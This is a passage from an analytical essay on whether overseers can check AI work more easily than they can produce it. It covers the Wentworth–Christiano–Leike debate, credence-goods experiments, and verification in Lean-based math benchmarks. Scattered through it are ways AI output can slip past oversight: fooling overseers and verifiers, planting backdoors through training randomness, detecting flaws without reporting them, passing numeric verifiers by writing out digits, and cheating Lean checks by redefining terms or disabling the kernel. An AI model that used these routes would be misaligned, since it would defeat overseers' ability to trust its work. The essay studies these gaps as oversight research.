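Wentworth used the example to question why the principle appeals to people. Many who find it obvious are thinking of NP, which contains only problems whose solutions are easy to check. The belief that these problems are harder to solve than to check therefore doesn't extend to problems outside NP, which reduces the principle to the claim that checking is easier than doing when checking is easy to begin with.

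Christiano replied in the comments that most people's confidence that checking is easier than doing comes from experience, not complexity theory. Reviewing a paper takes less work than writing one, and investigators often uncover a fraud with a tiny fraction of the effort that went into it. He thought the halting example showed only that borderline cases are hard to judge, which a pile of sand would show equally well. Anyone asked for a pile more than six inches tall can make one of twelve inches. Checking a pile of 6.000001 inches would require precise instruments and an exact definition of "tall", but the customer can avoid the problem by asking for a taller pile.

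The customer who wants a halting program might receive a program that searches for a contradiction in ordinary arithmetic and stops only if it finds one. Nobody can prove that this program halts unless arithmetic is inconsistent, so the customer can likewise send it back and ask for another.

Under this reply, the verifier no longer has to classify every program correctly. It can, for example, accept only programs without loops or recursive calls, all of which halt, and reject the rest. Such a verifier is sound and needs very little compute, but it is far from complete, since it rejects most useful programs. Whoever writes the program must then make it easy to check or supply a proof.

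Another commenter argued that, for a fixed yes-or-no question, checking a proof never has to be harder than finding one, because the verifier can ignore the proof and run the generator's method itself. That is true, but it does not help a weaker overseer, because running that method takes the computing power that checking was supposed to save.

Leike acknowledged that overseers who send back whatever is hard to check may reject correct work. He imagined an AI system writing code that depends on a certain number being prime. The system has a reliable intuition that the number is prime but cannot give any evidence, so the overseers would have to discard the code even if it was correct. He also discussed a more serious case, proposed by other researchers, in which an AI system designs a new drug. The system predicts biological processes very accurately but cannot explain them, so people could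 not tell whether the drug was safe without trials on patients, and trials could miss side effects that take many years to appear. Leike conceded that his method would not work well in such cases unless there was enough margin for error to learn from real outcomes. If many valuable results are like this, overseers who insist on checkable work will give up much of what makes a stronger system useful.

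### A flaw pointed out and no flaw at all

Wentworth answered that sending work back helps only when the overseer notices that something is doubtful. An adversary looks for results that will fool both the overseer and the verifier. In his view, the everyday examples seem convincing because so little depends on any one check. He wrote that if missing a problem in a paper carried the death penalty, almost nobody would consider themselves competent to review papers.

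Christiano replied that, by the same standard, nobody would be competent to write papers either. Delegation requires only that the overseer have a meaningful chance of catching a fraud. When the penalty is large, even a small chance can be enough. If a contractor gains $1,000 from an undetected fraud and loses $20,000 from a detected one, cheating loses money on average once the chance of detection exceeds one in 21. But this reasoning assumes that the contractor fears the penalty and that the customer can survive the undetected frauds. A customer whom a single fraud would ruin needs a much more reliable check.

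When the two turned to software security, Christiano agreed that verifying the security of arbitrary software is much harder than writing secure software. He said this is because the attacker can hide a weakness in one place while the defender has to watch every place. He thought the same principle offered a solution, since a correct claim that a particular piece of code has a particular weakness is usually easy to confirm. AI systems could search for weaknesses, and people would only have to judge their reports. He asked for an example of a real vulnerability that is still hard to verify after someone points it out.

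Wentworth thought the lack of examples was weak evidence, because people would tend not to notice such cases even if they were common. He cited unreliable juries as a sign that ordinary people often cannot follow a lawyer who has correctly identified a flaw in the other side's case. A third commenter objected that juries may also fail because courts explain the criteria badly or jurors ignore them.

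Christiano suggested looking for intermediate cases, such as flaws that take one, ten or a hundred hours to confirm. Software also allows an independent test, because someone who claims to have found a vulnerability can demonstrate it by attacking the system. Christiano had looked at entries from the Underhanded C Contest, in which programmers write innocent-looking code that secretly misbehaves, and reported that laypeople could recognise the tricks fairly quickly once somebody pointed them out. This is the most concrete evidence in the exchange, but it is only his impression of some of the entries, all of which were written by people.

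The physics debates that Christiano and Beth Barnes described two years earlier are a harder case for Leike, because neither side could locate the fatal error and a judge had nothing specific to confirm. Leike answered that people can sometimes learn to use a new kind of evidence. For example, people who cannot factor a huge number can learn how a statistical test for primality works and then accept its result.

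A further comment raised the difficulty that people could fix every problem an AI system points out, until it finds no more, and still not know that nothing is wrong. An input on which a program misbehaves is a certificate that the program has a flaw. No short certificate is known in general for the absence of flaws, just as none is known for a formula having no satisfying assignment.

When a system reports no flaws in a program, the strength of that evidence depends on how likely the system was to find and report one. Suppose one program in five has a serious flaw. If the system would report 80% of such flaws, a program with no reported flaw has about a 5% chance of being flawed. If it would report only 20%, the chance is about 17%, only slightly below the original 20%. Overseers who cannot find the flaws themselves need another way to estimate the reporting rate, such as planting known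 flaws and counting how many the system reports. This works only if the planted flaws resemble the real ones.

The difficulty can arise even when the overseer is the more capable party. Arbital's *Informed oversight* describes a strong agent that rewards a weaker one for its answers. The weaker agent solves a Sudoku puzzle that has many solutions, but submits only some of the digits. The stronger agent wants to reward digits that belong to a complete solution. It can solve the puzzle too, but most of the solutions it finds contain different digits, so it cannot easily tell whether the submitted ones belong to a solution. It lacks information that the weaker agent acquired while doing the task, namely the rest of the digits.

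A comment on the Arbital page gives a remedy: make the agent justify its answer. The full grid is a certificate that anyone can check. No such remedy is available for another example on the page, in which the overseer wants pictures of cats without hidden messages but cannot tell whether a picture contains one. The agent could prove that a message is present by showing how to extract it, but there is no short proof that a picture is clean. *Informed oversight* considers letting the overseer inspect the agent's reasoning as well as its answer, but objects that the overseer would then have to understand how the agent's mind works.

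### Properties that the buyer does not know about

So far, both sides of the dispute have assumed that the overseer knows the standard the work must meet. For example, a program must halt, a pile must exceed six inches, or software must not leak. Wentworth's later objection, in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), concerns cases in which the overseer does not know what the standard should include.

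Wentworth uses the example of things he has bought for his house, including a keyboard, a refrigerator and a pair of flip-flops. If he picked one at random and researched it thoroughly, he would expect to find a flaw that he had never noticed, that made his life worse, and that he would gladly have paid to fix. Manufacturers have little reason to fix such flaws, because buyers who don't notice them don't take them into account. Wentworth expects the same to happen if people delegate alignment research to AI systems. The work would have the qualities the overseers know to ask for, but it would fall short in important ways that don't occur to them.

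In the comments he applies this to choosing a refrigerator. He wants the one that best serves his long-term values, but he cannot write a test for that, because neither what he says he wants nor what he chooses matches those values exactly. If an AI system gave him a mathematical proof that a certain refrigerator was best for him, he could not check the proof's assumptions about his values, because he does not understand those values well enough. A proof checker could confirm every step, but the conclusion might still be wrong if the specification was not faithful to his values.

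Wentworth describes this as a problem outside NP. Another commenter objected that choosing a refrigerator is not a problem in the mathematical sense. One can at least describe a procedure that would solve a hard counting problem after an enormous amount of work, but nobody can describe one for choosing a refrigerator. The commenter is right, and this makes complexity theory less relevant to the dispute, because more computing power will not help an overseer who has no specification to apply it to.

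It is less clear how much the household goods prove. Another commenter pointed out that one could improve almost anything by spending enough on studying it, and that buyers reasonably spend much less. When this commenter learned more about popular products, most of the surprises were clever design choices that a buyer would never have thought to request. Wentworth's refrigerator presumably keeps his food cold, and he can check that without expertise.

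His examples support the claim that delegation often fails on properties the buyer has not thought of, but not that it usually fails on the product's main purpose. For AI oversight, the important question is which properties are overlooked. An uncomfortable keyboard is a nuisance, but an overlooked property of a method for controlling AI systems could defeat the method's purpose. Wentworth presented the post as his best guess at where he and Christiano differ, and others have disputed that Christiano believes checking is easy in general. The argument above needs only the weaker claim that checking is easier than doing, but its conclusion holds only if the overseer also knows what to check.

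Another of Wentworth's examples concerns evidence rather than values. A hundred workers each make one part of an expensive product, which works only if every part does. The product fails on its first and only launch. The worker who made one of the connectors cannot tell whether that part was at fault, because isolating the cause would be a large project. Everyone knows what success would have been, but they cannot tell from the result who did the job properly.

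### Services that buyers cannot judge afterwards

Economists call goods of this kind credence goods. In *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, Michael Darby and Edi Karni (1973) distinguished qualities that buyers can inspect before a purchase, qualities that they discover through use, and credence qualities, which they cannot cheaply judge even afterwards. In Darby and Karni's example, removing an appendix is worthwhile only if it is diseased, but the patient's experience afterwards is the same either way. Similarly, a driver whose car runs well after a repair does not know whether it needed the new part.

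These markets are a good test of the argument from everyday delegation. People constantly buy medical care and car repairs, so the fact that a kind of delegation is common does not show that customers can check the work.

*The Economics of Credence Goods* (Uwe Dulleck, Rudolf Kerschbamer and Matthias Sutter, 2011) reports a laboratory experiment with 936 participants on what keeps sellers honest. Each customer had either a minor or a major problem and did not know which. The seller knew, and chose both the treatment and the bill. A seller could give too little treatment, give more than necessary, or charge for a treatment the customer did not receive. In some versions, a liability rule prevented sellers from providing a treatment too small to solve the problem. In others, customers could verify which treatment they received, so sellers could not charge for a different one.

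In theory, either rule should be enough. Suppose the minor treatment costs the seller 2 and the major one costs 6. If the customer can see which treatment the seller provides, a seller who charges 5 for the minor treatment and 9 for the major one earns 3 either way and has no reason to choose the wrong one. At prices of 5 and 10, the major treatment earns more, so a sensible customer should expect to receive it whether or not it is necessary. Competition and common sense should therefore push sellers towards equal profits on the two treatments. Liability works more directly because the seller has to solve the problem, and the appropriate treatment is the cheapest way to do so, even if the seller bills for it dishonestly.

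In the experiment, liability made the market much more efficient, while letting customers verify the treatment had at most a minor effect. Letting sellers build a reputation made little difference. Competition lowered prices and increased trade, but without liability it did not make the market more efficient.

Customers who could verify the treatment saw exactly what the expert had done, but they did not know what their problem required. Many overseers of AI systems will be in the same position, and seeing the work is of limited use to an overseer who cannot say what should have been done. The liability rule protected customers, without improving their judgement, because the experimenters knew which treatment was sufficient and enforced the rule. Outside the laboratory, a court or regulator would need some way to establish which treatment was sufficient. The sellers were also people responding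 to money, so the size of these effects may not carry over to AI systems. But the experiment does weaken the inference that checking must be easy because delegation is widespread, since the rule that worked best did not depend on the customer's ability to check.

### When one model both solves and checks

Researchers can measure both abilities in a single language model. An early set of results went against the principle. In *The Generative AI Paradox*, West, Lu, Dziri and colleagues (2023) compared models with people at producing text or images and at understanding them. To test understanding, they asked models to pick the right answer from several candidates or to answer questions about material the models had generated themselves. The models matched or outperformed people at producing text or images but did worse than people at understanding them.

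The models' advantage over people was in producing work rather than checking it, though they were not necessarily worse at checking than at doing in absolute terms. The finding applies to models from 2023, and later ones have improved greatly at both. It is still a reason not to assume that a system that produces expert work can also judge it like an expert.

*Hard2Verify* (2025), by Pandit, Xu and colleagues, tests checking on harder material. Human annotators spent over 500 hours marking individual steps in leading models' solutions to recent, open-ended mathematics problems. The researchers asked 29 automatic verifiers to judge the steps or find the first mistake. A few did well, but most openly available verifiers lagged behind the closed commercial models.

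Checking a proof step by step is demanding because errors accumulate. If a verifier correctly accepts 95% of sound steps and its mistakes are independent, it will accept every step of a sound 20-step proof only about 36% of the time. The same verifier may be much better at deciding whether a final numerical answer is correct. Anyone who claims that models check better than they solve therefore has to specify which kind of checking they mean.

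OpenAI also compared a model's ability to tell that an answer is flawed with its ability to describe the flaw. A large gap would mean the model can detect flaws it does not report. Leike wrote that the gap was surprisingly small, and that his team had since struggled to produce a clear example of such unreported flaws in simple tasks or in code. He was worried that the gap did not shrink in larger models. The result gives some support to the plan of using AI systems to point out flaws to people, but it does not cover flaws the model fails to detect.

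In all three studies, the researchers had a standard for judging whether the tasks were done correctly. The studies are relevant to the premise that checking is easier than doing, but they do not show whether an overseer could have supplied that standard.

### Does the principle hold for research?

Leike used NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, as evidence that the principle extends to research. He estimated that writing a paper takes more than 1,000 hours, while reviewing it takes 12 (four reviews of three hours each). When separate committees reviewed some of the same papers, they still agreed on whether to accept a paper 77% of the time, and on accepting the most highly rated papers 94% of the time.

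These figures are less impressive than they look. NeurIPS accepts roughly a quarter of the papers it receives, and two committees that each picked a quarter at random would agree on about 62% of the papers. Reviewers can also agree and still be wrong, because they may share a mistaken belief or a taste for fashionable topics. Leike claimed only that the principle holds for writing a paper that the conference accepts. And most of the reviewers are researchers who write such papers themselves, so their performance is weak evidence of how well overseers would judge papers they could not write.

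Sometimes a paper does not contain the information needed to judge it. Wentworth gives the example of a biology paper claiming that a certain protein affects inflammation after skull surgery. A reader can look for manipulated statistics or clumsily invented data, but cannot tell from the paper alone whether the result is true. Other laboratories may have to repeat the experiment, which makes the effort of checking much closer to that of the original work.

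Leike also argued that alignment research in particular is easier to evaluate than to produce. If it were not, a person who found a solution could not convince anyone else, and every developer would have to discover it independently. Experts do learn from each other, so this is a good reason to think that they can check some alignment research. It does not show that they can check all of it, or work from an author who wanted to mislead them. In the same essay, Leike observed that alignment researchers largely disagree about whether any given piece of conceptual work is real progress. He also gave an example of a flaw that an expert reviewer might miss. A malicious system could plant a hidden weakness in a model just by controlling the random numbers used in training, and a reviewer who did not know this technique would see nothing wrong with the code.

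Whether checking is easier than doing may vary across the field. *Video and transcript of talk on automating alignment* treats evaluation as a central difficulty and some parts of alignment research as easier to evaluate than others. Leike's more recent essay, *Alignment is not solved* (2026), makes a similar distinction. In several areas, his colleagues at Anthropic can measure progress, for example by testing how often one AI system can provoke another into misbehaving. But they had made little progress on "hard fuzzy tasks", which lack a clear standard of success, despite working on them for much of 2025. He did not know why, but his best guess was that careful reasoning did not help on the fuzzy tasks for which they had reliable answers, so methods that rely on reasoning had nothing to add.

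Leike still expected automated research to succeed, because people can understand the work of a system at roughly their own level, and models can compensate for poor judgement by trying many ideas and repeating the most interesting experiments. A reader of the essay objected that science corrects its errors because different groups make different mistakes, whereas copies of one model, or closely related models, may all make the same one. The reader added that a model makes dozens of fuzzy judgements while writing an ordinary research program, including which results to plot and which patterns to mention to its overseers, so these judgements cannot all be set aside as separate tasks and checked.

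## Mathematicians state problems that they cannot solve

Open problems in mathematics mostly don't require fuzzy judgements of this kind. Once a problem is stated precisely, mathematicians can agree on what would settle it even if none of them knows how to settle it. This makes open problems the clearest real case of people specifying a task they cannot perform.

The mathematician Paul Erdős posed many hundreds of problems that he could not solve. One, which he dated to 1931, when he was 18, concerns sets of n different whole numbers between 1 and N in which no two subsets have the same sum. The numbers 1, 2, 4 and 8 have this property, and so do 3, 5, 6 and 7, which need only N = 7 instead of 8. Powers of two always work, with N = 2^(n−1). Erdős conjectured that N can never be much smaller than this, in the sense that it must be at least some fixed fraction of 2^n.

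The problem stayed open for about 95 years. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) reports that an OpenAI model, GPT-6 Astra, disproved the conjecture by showing that suitable sets exist for any fraction, however small. Erdős had stated exactly what would count as an answer, even though he was wrong about the answer itself.

He was not a typical weaker overseer, though, because he knew the definitions and had a rare sense of which questions were worth asking. Adamczewski and Bloom quote the mathematician Daniel Litt, who finds it is often much harder to discover the statement of a crucial lemma than to prove it. Open problems therefore show that experts can specify work beyond their own ability, but they don't show that novices can.

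Open problems have no answer key, so anyone who tests AI systems on them needs another way to check the answers. The research organisation Epoch AI has built two benchmarks that handle this in different ways.

### A verifier for each problem

The first benchmark, FrontierMath: Open Problems, launched in July 2026 with problems proposed by working mathematicians. Each of its 50 problems requires a concrete object that is hard to find but easy to check, much like an NP certificate. According to Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath*, some verifiers are very simple, such as a program that checks a whole-number solution to an equation, while others need specialised mathematical software.

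Nobody can test such a verifier on a real solution, because none exists yet. Epoch instead tests it on variants of the problem with known solutions, and has people and AI models review the code. These tests cannot show that the verifier will handle an unexpected kind of solution. In July 2026, Epoch removed two problems because their verifiers "would not detect correct solutions with high enough fidelity" (quoted by Adamczewski and Bloom).

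Epoch also deliberately allows some verifiers to accept strong numerical evidence in place of a proof, so they are not fully sound. For example, mathematicians believe that factoring certain large numbers within a time limit would take a general breakthrough. A program can easily confirm that a system has factored a few of them in time, but this does not prove that the system's method always works. Epoch waits for a mathematician to confirm a solution before counting the problem as solved in its headline results.

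A similar benchmark, HorizonMath, shows how a numerical check can accept an answer that does not solve the problem. Some of its problems ask for an exact formula for a number that mathematicians can calculate only approximately. The verifier compares the value of a proposed formula with many known digits of that number. A system could pass by writing out those digits, so HorizonMath uses a language model to reject such answers.

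A more basic limitation is that these verifiers, like NP certificates, can confirm that a suitable object exists but not that none does. One problem in Epoch's benchmark amounts to disproving the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, an open question about shapes. If the conjecture is true, no answer can pass. Epoch AI estimates, from rough guesses about each problem, that the share of problems unsolvable in the required form is very likely at least 10% and probably less than 40%. When every system fails on a problem, an overseer with only the verifier cannot tell whether the systems are too weak or the task is impossible.

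Most open problems do not fit this format at all, because they ask for a proof of a general statement.

### Conjectures stated in Lean

The second benchmark, FrontierMath Erdős, consists of 68 conjectures in Lean. A system must prove either the conjecture or its negation, so a false conjecture is still a solvable task. (A conjecture could in principle be independent of Lean's axioms, in which case neither proof exists.)

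Thomas Bloom, a mathematician who runs a website that catalogues Erdős's problems, chose the conjectures from 652 that were open in August 2026. He looked for problems that would merit a paper in a high-level journal if a person solved them. The Lean statements for 50 of the conjectures come from Formal Conjectures, Google DeepMind's open-source library of formalised open problems. An AI pipeline wrote the other 18, and Bloom compared each one with the original problem. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) warns that these 18 may still contain errors because Epoch's staff are not Lean experts, and says that Epoch was seeking further expert review.

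Writing the statements involved choices that no program could check. Where a problem contained several candidate questions, Bloom picked the one that best captured its spirit. The Hadwiger–Nelson problem needed more reworking. The problem is to find the fewest colours needed to paint the plane so that no two points exactly one unit apart have the same colour. Mathematicians know that the answer is 5, 6 or 7. A request for a value does not fit the prove-or-disprove format, and it allows empty answers such as "the smallest number of colours that works". The benchmark therefore has three conjectures, one for each value.

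Once the statement is fixed, checking a proof is much more mechanical. Lean's kernel is the part of the system that checks each step of a proof. Most opportunities for cheating lie in the software around it, so the benchmark uses Comparator, a checker from the organisation that develops Lean. Comparator accepts a submission only if it meets three conditions:

- The theorem is identical to the trusted statement, and so is every definition that the statement depends on.
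- The proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms. This excludes "sorry", a placeholder that stands in for a missing proof.
- The whole proof passes the kernel again from scratch, without relying on anything that the AI system's own copy of Lean reported.

Without the first condition, a submission could redefine a term to make the conjecture trivially true. Without the third, it could use a Lean option that switches off the kernel's checks. However, *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) describes a bug in earlier versions of Lean that Comparator does not address. The bug could make a command report success although no theorem had passed the kernel. At least three proofs claimed for the model DeepSeek-Prover-V2 depended on it, so the paper recommends that evaluators also use corrected versions of Lean.

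According to Adamczewski and Bloom, a user still has to trust the kernel, Comparator, and the sandbox in which Comparator runs. The user must also trust that the statement expresses what Erdős asked, since Comparator cannot check this.

Five models each attempted every conjecture once, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra resolved two (3%), and the others resolved none. In further attempts with larger budgets and different settings, Astra resolved three more, including the 1931 conjecture. All the attempts together cost over $220,000 in computing. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), a page that tracks the benchmark, lists 17 of the 68 as solved by 29 October 2026. Many of the solutions were among the more than 700 proofs that OpenAI released that month.

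The alternative to a mechanical check is to have experts read the solutions, which takes a lot of work. In the second round of First Proof, another project that tests AI systems on research mathematics, thirty experts reviewed 39 written solutions, with two or three reading each one. Unlike Comparator, they could give credit for novelty and clear writing, but the organisers would have to repeat the review for every new system.

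Writing a proof in Lean can be expensive. An OpenAI model resolved another of Erdős's problems, the unit distance conjecture, in an 18-page written proof. The Lean version ran to 1.2 million lines, mainly because it had to prove a deep theorem that the paper could cite. So a system with a correct argument may run out of money before it can write the argument in Lean.

Missing definitions can prevent people from stating a problem. In November 2025 the mathematician Kevin Buzzard gave the example of the Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture, which equates two quantities attached to certain curves. At the time, Lean's main mathematical library, Mathlib, defined the curves but neither quantity.

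### One theorem, three formalisations

A formal statement can easily mean the wrong thing, even when the theorem comes from a first calculus course. According to the extreme value theorem, a continuous function on an interval from a to b, endpoints included, has a maximum there. Each of the three formal versions below looks like a reasonable translation.

| Version | Statement | Is it true? |
|---|---|---|
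| Faithful | If a ≤ b and f is continuous on [a, b], there is a c in [a, b] such that, for every x in [a, b], f(x) ≤ f(c). | Yes, and the proof depends on continuity. |
| False | If f is continuous on [a, b], there is a c in [a, b] such that, for every x in [a, b], f(x) ≤ f(c). | No. If a = 1 and b = 0, the interval is empty, so there is no c. |
| Trivial | If a ≤ b and f is continuous on [a, b], then for every x in [a, b] there is a c in [a, b] such that f(x) ≤ f(c). | Yes. Take c = x. |

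The false version leaves out the condition that a is at most b, which mathematicians take for granted when they write [a, b]. In Lean, [a, b] means the set of numbers that are at least a and at most b, and the notation is valid even when a is larger than b, which makes the set empty. This fault is fairly easy to discover, since a system that tries to settle the statement will probably disprove it with an empty interval.

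The trivial version is more dangerous because nothing fails. It only reverses the order of "there is a c" and "for every x", so c may depend on x. The statement no longer implies that f has a maximum, and it holds even for functions that are not continuous. Comparator would accept a one-line proof of it. Only a reader who compares the statement with the theorem or wonders why the proof is so short will notice the mistake.

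### Correct answers to the wrong question

In November 2025, Aristotle, an AI system from the company Harmonic, proved a Lean statement of Erdős problem 124. Nguyễn announced the result to Lean users in the discussion thread *Erdos 124 AI Solution* (2025). Buzzard replied that somebody who knew the problem should confirm that the Lean statement was right before anyone got excited.

Bloom then explained that Erdős had asked two versions of the question. Aristotle had solved the easier one, which appeared in two fairly obscure problem collections in 1997. That solution did not seem to help with the harder version, which appeared in the original 1996 paper. Bloom speculated that Erdős may have meant the harder version both times and miswritten it in the collections. In that case, the Lean statement matched what Erdős had written but not what he meant, and comparing it with the printed text would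 not have revealed the error.

Faults of this kind are common among the answers that AI systems get right. Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, describe a Google DeepMind project that ran an AI system on 700 Erdős problems then listed as open. The system wrote its proofs in ordinary mathematical prose and used its own verifier to discard weak ones, which left 212 answers for mathematicians to examine. They could give a definite verdict on 200:

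| Verdict | Answers | Share of the 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Fundamentally flawed | 137 | 68.5% |
| Technically correct, but not an answer to the intended question | 50 | 25% |
| Correct, and an answer to the intended question | 13 | 6.5% |

Of the 63 technically correct answers, 50 (79%) missed the intended question. Those 50 answers came from 700 problems, or about 7%, so the 79% is not the share of problem statements that were faulty. A misread problem is often much easier than the intended one, so an unselective search through hundreds of open problems will produce many correct answers to misread problems.

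The usual cause was a term with more than one accepted meaning. The AI system had not received the list of conventions on Bloom's website, so it often chose a valid meaning that Erdős had not intended. Supplying the conventions would easily fix this. Other faults came from copying errors, and at least one came from Erdős himself. He misstated problem 75 in one of his papers, the website transcribed it accurately, and only outside experts noticed the mistake.

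Even a problem statement with no errors can be ambiguous because of a single word. Before FrontierMath Erdős, another research team ran a proof-search agent on all 353 Erdős statements then in Formal Conjectures. It resolved nine statements from seven problems, but Adamczewski and Bloom count only four of those problems as unambiguously resolved. Problem 741 uses the word "density", the long-run share of whole numbers that belong to a set. This share can keep fluctuating, so "density" could mean its highest long-run value, its lowest, or a single value that it must settle on. The agent disproved the version that requires a single value and proved the version that uses the highest, but the version that uses the lowest is still open.

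The experts did not always agree either. In the Google project, five mathematicians graded the answer to problem 1051. Four accepted a step that appealed to "standard comparison theorems", but the fifth thought it too loose, and they still disagreed after discussing it. Checking the proof in Lean would have settled whether the step was valid, but it would not have helped with the 50 answers to unintended questions, because each correctly answered the question as the system had interpreted it.

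### Faults in the benchmarks

Developers train and compare theorem-proving systems on collections of Lean statements, most of which come from textbooks and competitions. Ammanamanchi and colleagues audited five widely used collections and modified copies made by other groups, about 10,000 problems in total. Their automatic checkers produced 4,833 warnings. In 398 cases the checkers also proved that something was wrong, for example by finding a counterexample or showing that the theorem's conditions contradict each other.

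That is about one proven fault for every 25 problems, but it is not an error rate, because the copies overlap, so the same fault can appear several times, and some warnings are false alarms. The checkers also miss most differences in meaning. They would probably not flag the trivial version of the extreme value theorem, because it is true and its conditions are consistent.

Many of the warnings involved operations that Lean defines differently from ordinary mathematics. Lean gives every division an answer, and the answer to 2/0 is 0. For natural numbers, which have no negatives, 2 − 3 is also 0. A statement that doesn't exclude such cases may be false or much too easy to prove.

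One error made a problem's condition impossible to meet. The problem required N to be the shortest period of a repeating sequence but did not exclude zero. Shifting a sequence by zero places leaves it unchanged, so zero always counts as a shorter period, and any conclusion follows from the impossible condition.

In another case the English text was already wrong, so even a faithful Lean translation would be false. A problem described the whole-number solutions of x² + y² − 1 = 4xy by the formula x + u√3 = (2 + √3)ⁿ, where u = y − 2x. The correct formula swaps x and u. For the solution x = 0, y = 1, we have u = 1, so the left side of the printed formula is √3, which is not a power of 2 + √3.

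Such faults can raise or lower a system's score, because the system gains credit for proving a trivial statement and loses it for failing to prove a false one.

### The dispute over the Navier–Stokes proof

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars to anyone who could settle whether a smooth three-dimensional flow can break down. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), published on 8 September, announced that one of the company's AI systems had proved that such a flow can break down. OpenAI released a written proof and a Lean formalisation, which raises two separate questions about faithfulness: whether the Lean theorem states the problem that Clay posed, and whether the Lean proof follows the written one.

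The first question affects whether OpenAI has solved the problem. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* reports that the company says it has proved statements C and D of Clay's official formulation, but does not intend to claim the prize. The result covers a fluid subject to an outside force. According to Scientific American, Clay's wording includes the force, but most experts leave it out because they assume it doesn't affect whether a flow can break down. A proof could therefore satisfy the official wording without settling the version most experts have in mind. Anyone who reads the official text can see this choice, unlike the misprint that Bloom suspected in problem 124.

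*Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) addresses the second question. It accepts that the Lean code shows the theorem to be correct, but argues that the code gives no assurance about the written proof. For example, suppose someone wants to prove that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x ≥ −1, and writes that it equals (x − 1)(x + 1)². This is wrong, because at x = 0 the first expression is 1 and the second is −1. When Bastounis and colleagues asked an AI system to turn this argument into Lean, it used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), without saying so. Lean therefore accepted a valid proof of the theorem even though the written argument was wrong.

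They found similar differences in OpenAI's work. One concerns an operator N, which measures how fast a function changes in a fixed direction on a two-dimensional surface. The written proof undoes this operation and has to bound the result, N⁻¹F, using bounds on the original function F. According to the proof, bounds on F and its derivatives up to order m + 4 are enough to bound the derivatives of N⁻¹F up to order m. The closest Lean theorem requires bounds up to order m + 5, so it proves less.

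The extra derivative comes from a difference in how the two proofs show that an infinite series has a finite sum. Both proofs split F into waves with frequencies k on a two-dimensional grid. In the written proof, the four additional derivatives make the terms shrink like 1/|k|⁴, and undoing N loses one power, which leaves 1/|k|³. The number of grid points at distance about r from the centre grows in proportion to r, so their total contribution shrinks like 1/r², and the sum is finite. The Lean proof uses an existing result that requires terms to shrink like 1/|k|⁴, so it has to assume one more derivative.

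This mismatch means only that nobody can cite the Lean code as a check of that line in the paper. It does not appear to indicate an error in the written proof, whose count of derivatives is consistent. It also does not weaken the Lean theorem, because the formal proof reaches its conclusion with the weaker bound. Bastounis and colleagues make no claim about whether the written proof is correct.

They trace such mismatches to the way AI systems formalise proofs. The system revises its Lean code until Lean accepts it, and no step compares the code's reasoning with the written argument. If the written proof contains an error, this even makes the system more likely to find a different proof.

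An overseer who only wants to know whether the theorem is true can skip the written proof and check that the Lean statement and its definitions match Clay's wording. This takes expertise, but far less reading than the 166-page paper. Quanta Magazine reported that the Lean check had given mathematicians confidence in the result, but said it was still subject to further scrutiny.

But mathematicians usually want to know more than whether a statement is true. Bastounis and colleagues quote a September 2026 declaration, initiated by 25 Fields Medal winners, which calls problem-solving a tool and a proxy for understanding. The written proof matters for understanding, and a mistaken one could mislead readers even if the theorem is true. Lean had established that the disproof of Erdős's 1931 conjecture was correct, but Bloom recast the argument in terms of lattices, a more natural setting for him,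 to understand it. He and Adamczewski describe their summaries as placeholders until experts write a full account. "Prove or disprove this statement" accurately specifies the task of finding out whether a conjecture is true, but it leaves out much of what mathematicians hope to learn from a proof.

### What a worst-case theorem says about one statement

Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no program can translate all mathematical text faithfully. Their example is a textbook that lists every polynomial with whole-number coefficients in ten variables, n and x₁ to x₉. For one polynomial on the list, the book defines M as the smallest n for which no natural numbers x₁ to x₉ make the polynomial equal zero. It then sets r = 1/(M + 1) and states that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1.

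The algebra is trivial, but the remark is meaningless if no such M exists. By the theorem, no algorithm can determine whether M exists for every polynomial on the list, even with an oracle that solves the halting problem. A translator that always produced either a faithful translation or a correct refusal would have to determine whether M exists, so no such translator is possible. More elaborate definitions make the task harder, without limit.

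The simpler polynomial x₁ + x₂ − n shows what can go wrong. It equals zero for every n when x₁ = n and x₂ = 0, so there is no M. But Lean's operation for finding the smallest member of a set of natural numbers returns 0 when the set is empty. A careless translation would set M to 0 and r to 1, and Lean would accept the remark as proved.

The theorem rules out a single procedure that gives the right answer for infinitely many definitions, but a reader can still settle an individual case, as in the last example, which took one line. Similarly, Turing's theorem does not stop programmers from proving that a particular program halts. An overseer can also return an unclear statement to its author, much as Christiano's customer sends back a program that is hard to check.

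A translator may not need to know whether M exists. It could write "there is a smallest such n, and the identity holds for it", and leave the truth of that claim open. Formal Conjectures does the same for hundreds of statements whose truth nobody knows. The impossibility result rules out a perfect automatic translator only if the translator must refuse whenever a definition fails, which requires it to settle mathematical questions as well as translate. For an overseer with one statement to check, however, it is more useful to know how often people and programs miss faults in similar statements.

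Programs have a poor record so far. In spring 2026, Meta announced that it had formalised 26 mathematics textbooks, with about 45,000 verified declarations, relying mainly on AI systems to check the meaning. According to quotations that Bastounis and colleagues collected, one Lean user examined a book in which Meta claimed to have formalised 56% of the target statements, and could not find one without a fatal error. The quotations are complaints from a discussion forum, not a systematic audit, but the people who made them had read the code.

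A controlled test supports this. In *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization*, Feng, Mao and colleagues (2026) asked eight models to compare 460 informal statements with their Lean versions and mark every discrepancy. GPT-6 Astra was the best at locating defects, but it found all of them in only 34.3% of the defective statements, and in only 4.5% of those with two or more defects. When the researchers withheld the surrounding text, some statements no longer had a definite meaning. The best model recognised only 28.2% of these and gave verdicts on the rest that the text could not support.

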